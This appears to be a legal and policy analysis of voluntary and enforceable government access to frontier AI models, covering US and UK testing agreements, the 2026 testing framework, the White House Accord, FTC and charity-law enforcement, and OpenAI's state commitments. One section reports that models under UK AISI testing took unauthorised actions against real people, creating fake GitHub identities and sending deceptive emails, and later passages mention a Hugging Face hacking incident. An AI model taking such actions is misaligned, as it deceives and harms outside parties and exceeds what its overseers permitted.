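An advisory body cannot order a developer to provide information or access to its systems, but the leading developers have often agreed to do so when asked. UK AISI and CAISI have both tested frontier models under such voluntary agreements. Because developers have no legal duty to enter these agreements, they largely decide what the testers see.

### What consent changes

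An official who logs in to a developer's internal model without permission may commit a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in Britain or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States, but doing so with the developer's permission is lawful. A public body needs little authority of its own to accept access that a developer offers. A British government department can generally do what a private person may do, such as sign an agreement or read a document it is sent. In the United States, Congress has given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, broad authority to do research with companies.

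A developer's consent makes the testing lawful but gives the public body no right to insist on it. The developer can choose which model is tested, which tests are run, how long the testing lasts and what the testers may publish. Agreeing to one test does not oblige it to disclose other information or allow further testing.

Knowingly and wilfully giving a US federal agency materially false information is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even when a company provides the information voluntarily.

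### CAISI's agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agreements set up a framework for NIST to receive major new models from each company before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

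NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding. Agencies usually use memoranda to record what each side intends to do without creating obligations that a court would enforce, but a memorandum can be a contract if its wording shows that the parties meant it to be one. NIST also uses cooperative research and development agreements, which are contracts with their own statutory rules on confidentiality. An official who wants to rely on an agreement should therefore check its text, not just its title, for terms such as "shall", a notice period, or a clause saying that it creates no binding obligations. Even a binding agreement would cover only the models and tests it describes.

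CAISI has been in a weak position. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to two unnamed former officials, the White House recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention.

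CAISI's new name includes "Super Intelligence", in line with a 29 September order directing federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the order does not change statutes or existing contracts, so it gives CAISI no new power over developers. The informal reporting line could matter more to developers. One that agreed to share sensitive files with a technical office in the Commerce Department should check whether its agreement also lets the White House see them.

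### The testing framework of August 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The National Security Agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order requires appropriate protection for confidential information and intellectual property, including limits on how the government uses what it receives.

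Section 3(c) stops officials from using the framework as a permission regime, but section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. BIS could therefore still send a survey under section 705. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue for breach of the order and would need to rely on a separate agreement or statute.

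Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that officials completed the framework by the deadline. The White House announced this on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the start date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports the following:

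- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.
- Companies should submit models that are as close to launch as possible, not early versions.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review in a high-security environment with detailed logs of access.
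- The developer's own employees may have only limited access to the model during the review.

The last term would be surprising in a voluntary scheme because it would restrict internal use, which the three state laws leave to the developer. But it would apply only to a model the developer had chosen to submit.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it creates. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates what the order's text requires, because a developer can release a model without taking part. The description would be fair if officials punished companies that declined, and secrecy makes such punishment harder for outsiders to detect.

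### UK AISI's access

UK AISI has no statutory power to demand anything from a developer, so it relies on companies agreeing to let it test their models. A developer that refuses commits no offence, and UK AISI cannot ask a court to order access. Some British regulators can require companies to provide information, but for their own purposes. The Information Commissioner, for example, can demand information to check compliance with data protection law, but could not use that power to find out whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

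The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the government repeated the aim more cautiously in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. By September 2026 it had not proposed a bill.

UK AISI has nevertheless had access that many regulators lack. Nolan reports that in July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without key cyber-safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. The Commission needs a formal decision under Article 92 to require similar access.

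### "Believe" and "should" in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

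The Accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord's signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" these layers, though Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the Accord "mandates" them. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies explains that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had violated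 such wording. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Near the end, the signatories make a firmer statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is closer to a promise, but a court would still have trouble enforcing it as a contract because it sets no deadline or standard. The president also called the Accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody meant to create legal obligations. According to National Law Review, the Accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not require companies to publish the audits.

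Sanger (2026) reported that the signatories also agreed to let outside experts work alongside their developers and raise the alarm if something went wrong. None of the Accord's four layers contains this commitment. The third layer mentions only an external auditor or evaluator, and a company could hire one just for occasional visits. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised embedded evaluators earlier in September, which may explain the confusion.

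Even if the Accord were binding, it would be of little use to an official seeking evidence, because the auditors report to the company's board and the Accord does not entitle the government to see their findings.

### Withdrawing consent

A developer can leave a non-binding arrangement whenever it likes, including halfway through a test. The testers must then stop, because they no longer have permission to use the system. If the agreement is a contract with a notice period, leaving before that period ends would be a breach, but the agency would struggle to prove the monetary value of a cancelled test.

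If a developer withdraws from a testing agreement, the agency can keep the results it already has unless the agreement requires it to delete them. It may also be able to share them with other parts of government. A careful developer would limit this in advance, for example by barring CAISI from passing results to the FTC. The FTC could still use its own powers to demand the company's copies.

Leaving a voluntary testing agreement can also trigger duties under other laws. If a large developer has promised government testing in the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, it must either keep that promise or drop it publicly, by publishing a revised framework with its reasons.

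### Broken promises and the FTC

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC can act against a company for breaking a promise without proving that the company had a legal duty to make it. It has brought many cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Google of misrepresenting its compliance with the US–EU Safe Harbor, a data protection scheme that companies joined voluntarily.

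The same reasoning could apply to a developer's public statements about safety. A company might advertise that government experts test every new model before release, then release one without that test. Customers might well choose a product because of that claim, and the FTC would only have to check whether the test took place.

The Accord would be harder to enforce this way. Its statement that companies "should" have controls is an opinion about good practice, and a company does not deceive anyone merely by failing to follow an opinion it sincerely holds. The FTC would have a stronger case if it relied on the sentence saying that each company is committed to the controls, and on what executives said afterwards. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the leaders of every major American lab had "committed to implementing robust internal controls", and that this should give people more confidence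 in the technology. If a signatory kept repeating such claims but had never hired an external evaluator, the FTC could argue that the company was misleading its customers. The company would probably answer that the Accord sets no deadline and that words like "robust" are too vague to mislead anyone.

Three limits make section 5 a poor substitute for a duty to cooperate:

- A promise that a developer made only to CAISI, in a confidential agreement, is not a statement to consumers.
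- Customers may not care how a company tests a model that they cannot use, so a broken promise about internal models may not be material.
- A developer can stop making the claim. Changing a policy openly is usually lawful, and the FTC would have a case only about the period when the claim was false.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can order the company to stop, and breaching that order carries penalties. Private individuals cannot sue under section 5, though many states have similar laws that allow private suits.

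Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, and that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has promised to enforce existing law strictly. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have accused a frontier developer of breaking a promise about government testing.

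### When pressure makes consent involuntary

Officials may try to persuade a company, even bluntly, but a request that carries a threat can be unconstitutional. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but its letters thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the books, and the state argued that he had done so freely. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard a public official's thinly veiled threats, and held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

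The Court applied the same idea in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). The association alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to stop doing business with gun groups, and had told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped. The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Courts in such cases consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient reasonably understood the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences.

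Both cases concerned officials who used pressure to suppress speech. To win by relying on them, a developer that felt forced to share test results would first have to show that the pressure punished or restricted its own speech or someone else's. The law on searches offers a closer parallel. In Bumper v. North Carolina (1968), a woman let police search her house after they told her they had a warrant. The Court held that this was not valid consent, because she had only submitted to a claim of lawful authority. If an official tells a developer that it "must" open its model when no law requires it, the developer's consent may not be valid either.

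Recent events make it hard to tell how voluntary the testing is. In June 2026, days after the president signed the order creating the voluntary framework, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off two models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to consider how that episode affects companies' compliance with the framework. A developer that received an invitation in August could reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined.

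That kind of fear does not by itself make consent involuntary. An agency may remind a company of a power it has and would have good reason to use, so BIS could mention that a section 705 survey is possible. The risk that consent is involuntary grows when officials threaten a consequence unrelated to the request, such as the loss of an export licence for another product, or hint about a pending merger. Officials would be wise to say in writing that participation is voluntary, and to keep people who decide on licences or contracts out of the conversation.

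A developer that believes officials coerced it can ask a federal court to forbid further threats, but it may not recover damages. After the Supreme Court's ruling in Vullo, an appeals court held that the official sued in that case was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Few companies would want to sue a government that also buys their products.

### Keeping voluntary submissions confidential

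Anyone may request records from US federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person or company. For years, information submitted voluntarily had stronger protection than information an agency had compelled. The leading case, Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1992), concerned candid safety reports that a nuclear industry body gave the regulator on condition that it keep them private. The federal appeals court in Washington held that voluntary information is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. For compelled information, the company or the agency had to meet a stricter test, usually by showing that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

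The Supreme Court narrowed that difference in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for data on how much each shop received from the food stamp programme. The Court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. A developer should therefore get a written assurance before it sends anything to CAISI, and mark each document as confidential. Test results sent under section 705 could now qualify on much the same terms.

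CAISI's own test results are less certain to qualify for Exemption 4, because it covers information obtained "from a person" and CAISI produces the scores itself. The government could still withhold parts that reveal the developer's secrets, and could classify findings that endanger national security. A cooperative research and development agreement with the developer would also let CAISI protect certain jointly produced results from disclosure for up to five years, which is a practical reason to prefer it to a memorandum.

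The White House reporting line could also affect public access to test reports. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover presidential staff whose only function is to advise the president. If the reports went only to such an office, journalists could have no right to request them, though any copies kept at CAISI would still be subject to the Act. The Act's exemptions do not entitle an agency to withhold information from Congress.

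European and British confidentiality rules depend less on whether the developer shared information voluntarily. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information that it obtains in carrying out its tasks, including trade secrets and source code. This duty protects a company that voluntarily gives the AI Office access to a model as much as one that does so under a formal decision. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information from an outside source if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. UK AISI could therefore usually refuse to release a developer's files if it had promised to keep them confidential.

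### What voluntary access has produced

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. CAISI's predecessor had agreements with two leading developers in August 2024, a month before BIS proposed a mandatory reporting rule that never took effect. UK AISI tested Mythos before the Commission had the power to demand access to it.

Developers who consent to testing can also give testers deeper access than a cautious regulator would order. During its July tests, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI says the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents. It disclosed them publicly even though they embarrassed both companies and the institute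 itself, and it is now building new network controls. This is good evidence that testers who depend on developers' goodwill can still report bad news. It also shows that deep access is dangerous when the testers' own containment is weak, and this risk would be the same under a compulsory power.

Trust is harder to measure, but a company may be more open about a weakness with a friendly laboratory than with a body that can fine it. The nuclear industry made a similar argument in Critical Mass, where it wanted its safety reports kept private so that they would stay candid. Compulsory powers do not always end cooperation, however. In August, for example, the Commission sent no requests to some providers that were already talking to it.

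The main weakness of voluntary access is that the developer chooses what to show. The Congressional Research Service warns that the August framework could leave gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The reported terms seem to create two other gaps. Reviewers would see a model only when it is nearly ready to launch, so they could not examine it during the months when employees were already using it. The terms would also exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that most worry US officials.

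The type of access evaluators get matters as much as which model they test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test can appear successful if evaluators check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. They need to see every step to tell whether the agent made a serious mistake. A developer that gives evaluators an account but withholds logs of those steps could satisfy a loosely worded agreement and still prevent a useful test.

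When a company refuses, the testers have no remedy. If their agreement restricts what they can publish, they may even have trouble telling the public about the refusal. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the secrecy of the August framework on similar grounds, arguing that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it.

David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, defended the Accord as far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. Ben Buchanan, who helped write a similar set of pledges that companies made to President Biden in 2023, told Sanger that his colleagues knew even then that pledges alone would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the industry. Law professor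 Kimberlee Weatherall objects in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the Accord lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for breaches.

Experience so far suggests that voluntary testing is a useful way to learn about the models of companies that want to cooperate. It provides much less assurance about a company that has something to hide or decides, under commercial pressure, that a test would take too long.

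### The example demand with one item supplied

Suppose CAISI sends a developer a letter requesting its existing test results, a safety case and access for outside testers. The developer supplies the results within the requested 30 days but declines to write a safety case or let outside testers in. It has broken no law, unless it made a binding promise elsewhere. The deadline was only a request, and supplying the test results does not oblige the developer to meet the other requests.

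CAISI should first check whether an existing arrangement covers the model. Most arrangements fit poorly because the developer has not released the model, though its employees use it.

| Arrangement | Does it cover an internal model? | What could the government receive? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Unclear; they concern major new models before and after release | Access on the agreed terms |
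| August 2026 framework | Probably not until the developer plans a release | Access for up to 30 days |
| White House Accord | Yes, during training and deployment | Nothing; auditors report to the company |
| UK AISI's testing | Only if the developer agrees | Whatever the developer offers |

If the developer says it has sent every test result but leaves out the worst ones, it may have made a false statement to a federal agency. It would be safer to say that the set is incomplete. Before sending the files, the developer should also ask for a written assurance of confidentiality and a limit on who else in government may read them.

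CAISI cannot penalise the refusals, but it can refer them to an agency with its own powers. BIS could use section 705 to ask about the developer's safety reasoning, which the government does not yet have. The FTC could order a special report. If the developer has told customers that independent experts test all its models, including internal ones, its refusal to admit testers could also prompt an investigation for deception.

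If a developer refuses a voluntary testing agreement, the official who replies should ask why, offer supervised testing on the developer's own servers, and propose a shorter list of questions in place of a full safety case. Developers that fear leaks or delay may accept those terms. The official should not say that the company will lose its other government contracts if it refuses.

If UK AISI sent the same letter and the developer refused, UK AISI would have fewer options, because no British regulator has a general power to demand safety evidence about frontier models. It could only negotiate, tell ministers or, if its agreement with the developer allowed it, say publicly that it had not tested the model.

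## Turning an agreement into an enforceable duty

If officials want voluntary cooperation to last, they need the company to commit to it in a form that a regulator or court can enforce. A company may agree to this in order to end an investigation, close a deal or win a government contract.

### What makes a promise binding

Suppose a developer promises to "share safety information about advanced models with the government". An authority that wanted to enforce this would need four things:

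- a statute that lets it accept the promise as a legal duty;
- definite terms, so that a judge can tell whether the company kept its word (this promise names no document, model or deadline);
- a way to check, because a company that hides a bad result looks just like one that has none;
- a penalty for breach.

US law on foreign investment similarly requires an agreement with a company to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The former negotiator writing in Homeland Security Newswire explains this test and uses it to criticise the White House Accord.

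An ordinary contract can sometimes make a company's promise to submit a safety case enforceable without a special statute. But an agency loses no money if the company breaks that promise, so it would have to persuade a judge to order the company to submit the document.

### Commitments under Article 93(3)

If a provider offers mitigation measures for a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, Article 93(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can offer remedies to end a case without a formal finding that it broke the law.

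The Commission can make a commitment binding only if it is a mitigation measure. A promise to keep a safeguard switched on clearly counts, but a promise to write a safety case is harder to describe as mitigation. The Commission could get around this by making reporting and testing part of the measure. For example, a developer might commit to restrict what an internal model can do on the company's network, send the AI Office test results every three months to show that the restriction works, and let outside testers try to defeat it. Commitments in competition cases often include similar independent monitoring.

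The European Commission can reopen closed penalty proceedings under Article 6(2) of its Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 if a provider does not respect its binding commitments. It can also reopen them if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. If the provider made its commitments before any penalty proceedings began, there are none to reopen, so the Commission would have to start them.

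The Commission's power to fine the company for the breach itself is less certain. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested" under Article 93, but the provider offers a commitment and the Commission accepts it, so a commitment may not count as "requested". The competition rules avoid this problem by explicitly allowing fines for breaching a binding commitment. In 2013 the Commission used that rule to fine Microsoft 561 million euros, because the company had promised to show Windows users a choice of web browsers and then left the choice screen out of an update for more than a year.

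The Commission could argue that a commitment becomes a requested measure once a decision makes it binding. But it would be safer to request the same steps as a measure under Article 93(1) after a breach, and fine the company if it still refused. This would take time, so the commitment should include early reporting dates that let the Commission detect a breach quickly.

### Consent orders with the FTC

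When the FTC believes a company has deceived consumers, it can offer to settle the case through a consent order. The company usually admits no wrongdoing but accepts that the FTC has jurisdiction and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC publishes the proposed order for comment, normally for 30 days, before making it final. A company that breaks a final order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure to comply counts as a separate violation.

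The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook shows how such a duty works over time. The FTC had accused the company of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The order lasted 20 years and required a privacy programme with independent assessments. The first assessment covered 180 days and each later one covered two years, with 60 days to finish each. Facebook had to send the first report to the FTC, and later ones only within ten days of a request.

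The assessments did not prevent a serious breach. PwC, the accounting firm that did them, reported that Facebook's controls were effective for a period ending in February 2017. During that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order and accepted a stricter one. The new order gave the FTC a say in choosing the assessor, barred the assessor from relying mainly on managers' claims, and required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally.

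An AI safety order should include those later protections from the start, because an assessor who reads only the developer's summary of its tests could repeat PwC's mistake.

The terms also need to be specific. LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, refused to settle a case about its data security, so the FTC imposed an order requiring a "reasonably designed" security programme. A federal appeals court threw the order out in 2018 because a judge could not tell what the company had to do. An order to maintain "an adequate safety case" would be open to the same objection, even if the company had accepted it.

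The FTC needs a plausible complaint of deception or unfairness to obtain a consent order, so it cannot open a case just to see a developer's test results. It can also set aside an existing order. In December 2025 it did this with a year-old consent order against Rytr, a company selling an AI writing tool, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that burdened AI.

### Agreements under foreign investment review

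The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It also reviews some smaller investments, for example when a foreign investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets at a company with sensitive technology. If a deal creates a risk, the committee can negotiate a mitigation agreement with the parties or impose conditions.

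These agreements can be intrusive. They often require a government-approved security officer, outside auditors, and access for government inspectors. Since December 2024 the maximum penalty per violation has been the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction, and the value of the party's stake in the American business. In 2024 CFIUS announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking an agreement linked to its merger with Sprint by failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. The committee can also reopen its review after a material breach if no other remedy is adequate.

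The committee has this leverage because the parties want to complete a deal that the President can block. CFIUS has nothing to review if a developer takes no foreign money, however dangerous its model is, and a developer that dislikes the terms can abandon the investment. The risk must also arise from the transaction. If a foreign state's investment fund bought a stake with access to unreleased models, CFIUS could reasonably ask for test results showing what the fund might learn or steal. It would have trouble justifying a demand for a safety case about whether the model could deceive the developer's own employees, because that danger would exist without the investor.

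Legislators could copy the form of these agreements and require one for something every frontier developer does, such as starting a large training run. The authority would need a statutory power to stop the training, because otherwise the company could refuse to negotiate.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), which the nonprofit still controls. To do this, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in this case are "all of humanity".

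The attorneys general of California and Delaware each obtained a list of commitments in return for not objecting. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection, although people often call both documents memoranda. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement that both sides signed, so its terms are easier to treat as a contract.

On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right to approve the company's safety decisions and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives its safety information.

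Much less of this information reaches the state.

| Subject | What OpenAI promised | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | A contractual right to approve safety decisions | A copy of the contract, and notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
| Progress | A public report at least once a year | The same public report |
| Meetings | Senior company staff every quarter; a nonprofit board committee twice a year | "Timely information" about operations and progress towards the mission |
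| Change of control, mission or headquarters, or loss of the nonprofit's special voting rights | 21 days' notice | All material facts, further information on request, and experts at the nonprofit's expense |
| Test results, safety cases and access to models | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The attorney general could ask for test results at a quarterly meeting, but OpenAI could argue that a spoken summary counts as timely information. The attorney general's right to hire experts at OpenAI's expense does not help, because it covers only the corporate changes in the fourth row.

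The commitments have had some effect. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony but found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The members are part-time directors, so they may depend on the company to tell them which issues need attention.

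The group also checked each commitment, and its results show how much the wording matters. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. The appointment met the term, though the campaigners called it the bare minimum. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission, citing the attack on Hugging Face. A bad outcome is weak evidence of what the directors were thinking, so to prove a breach an attorney general would need records of their decisions, which the memorandum does not expressly require the company to keep.

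### Enforcing the OpenAI commitments

California's memorandum with OpenAI contains no penalty. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. If OpenAI moved its headquarters without notice, the attorney general could ask a judge to order it to comply. A judge would be less willing to issue an order about "timely information", since OpenAI and the state could define the phrase differently.

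The attorney general's decision not to object was also conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, reports that both offices reserved the right to go to court. If OpenAI had withheld an important fact, California could try to challenge the restructuring itself. But a judge would hesitate to undo it now that investors have put $122 billion into the company, as they did in March 2026.

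Charity law may be more useful. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the attorneys general can enforce both the agreement's specific terms and the nonprofit directors' duties to the mission. The attorneys general could intervene if the safety committee approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons. California's charity supervision law lets the attorney general demand documents to check whether a nonprofit is carrying out its purpose. Those documents could include reports the committee received, although OpenAI might object to a demand for raw test data that only the company holds. Officials could not use charity law in this way against Google or Meta, because no charity controls them.

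California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used an ordinary legal power, the investigative subpoena, to seek answers about OpenAI's security incidents. He served it at the start of October 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and press reports do not mention a claim for breach of the memorandum. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

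Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation, monitoring systems, and secure testing environments.

A settlement of this lawsuit could create an enforceable duty, which the memorandum does not. If the parties agreed on an injunction and a judge approved it, OpenAI could face contempt proceedings for disobeying it. California's unfair competition law also sets a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for intentionally breaching such an injunction, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. A contempt hearing before a judge who already knows the case would be a more serious threat to OpenAI than the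 daily penalty, which is trivial for a company of its size.

### Safety conditions in government contracts

A government that buys access to a model can write safety duties into the contract without a law on frontier AI, because it is acting as a customer. A defence ministry could require the test results for the model it is buying, a safety case for its intended use and a user account for its own testers. If the developer refused after signing, the ministry could end the contract and claim compensation for any losses. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly asks for payment while hiding a breach that would have mattered to the government risks paying three times the government's losses.

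EU procurement law requires contract conditions to be linked to what the authority is buying. In Britain, the High Court ruled in R v Lewisham London Borough Council, ex parte Shell UK (1988) that a council had acted unlawfully by boycotting Shell's products to press the Shell group to leave apartheid South Africa. The council could choose its suppliers, but it could not use its purchasing to punish lawful conduct it disliked.

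American courts apply a similar limit when a condition affects speech. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), Congress had required groups receiving HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it controlled what the groups said outside the funded programme. A contract that required a developer to endorse the government's view of AI risk could be struck down for the same reason, but a duty to hand over tests of the purchased model is much less likely to be.

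The internal model in the example demand is hard to cover this way because the government is not buying it. An agency could justify questions about the model if the developer used it to write code for the purchased product or to monitor that product's security. A condition covering every model inside the company would look more like regulation, and the agency would need a better reason for it than being a large customer.

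### How far consent can extend an authority's powers

In the 1980s, Black and Hispanic firefighters sued the city of Cleveland for discrimination in promotions. The city agreed to reserve some promotions for minority candidates, and a judge approved the settlement as a consent decree. The firefighters' union objected that the civil rights statute would not have let the judge order this after a trial, because the promotions could benefit people who had not suffered discrimination. In Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland (1986), the Supreme Court upheld the decree by six votes to three, because the city's duties came from its agreement and the statute's limits on what a court could impose did not apply.

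The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in Commission v Alrosa (2010). De Beers had ended a competition case by promising to stop buying rough diamonds from its Russian rival Alrosa. The Court held that a company offering commitments knowingly accepts that they may go beyond what the Commission could have ordered. A developer could therefore agree to write a full safety case even if a regulator could only have compelled it to answer questions.

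However, the Supreme Court said in Local No. 93 that a consent decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the case, and further the aims of the law on which the case is based. The parties also cannot agree to break the law. The Court had already said in Insurance Corporation of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée (1982) that parties cannot agree to give a federal court power over a kind of case that the law does not let it hear. British courts apply the same rule to tribunals, and much the same limit applies to an agency whose powers come from a statute.

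A company can agree to a stronger remedy, but it cannot extend an agency's authority to a new subject. For example, a developer facing a genuine FTC complaint about false safety claims can agree to yearly testing that the FTC might not have won at trial. But if the AI Act does not cover models used only inside a company, the Commission cannot fine a developer under Article 101 for hiding such a model's test results, even if the developer agreed to disclose them.

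Whether a developer can waive a rule depends on whom the rule protects. It can waive rules that exist for its own benefit, such as those that give it time to reply or let it keep inspectors out of its offices. Limits on an agency's jurisdiction also protect the legislature, which decided what the agency should do, so the developer cannot waive them. A developer that signed an agreement outside those limits could challenge it years later, perhaps just when the agency needed the information.

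A developer also cannot give away other people's rights. The court in Local No. 93 confirmed that a consent decree cannot impose duties on someone who did not agree to it. In Groupe Canal+ v Commission (2020), the Court of Justice annulled a decision accepting commitments from the film studio Paramount because the commitments interfered with a broadcaster's contractual rights. If a developer runs its model in another company's data centre, officials who want to inspect the hardware should get that company to sign the agreement too.

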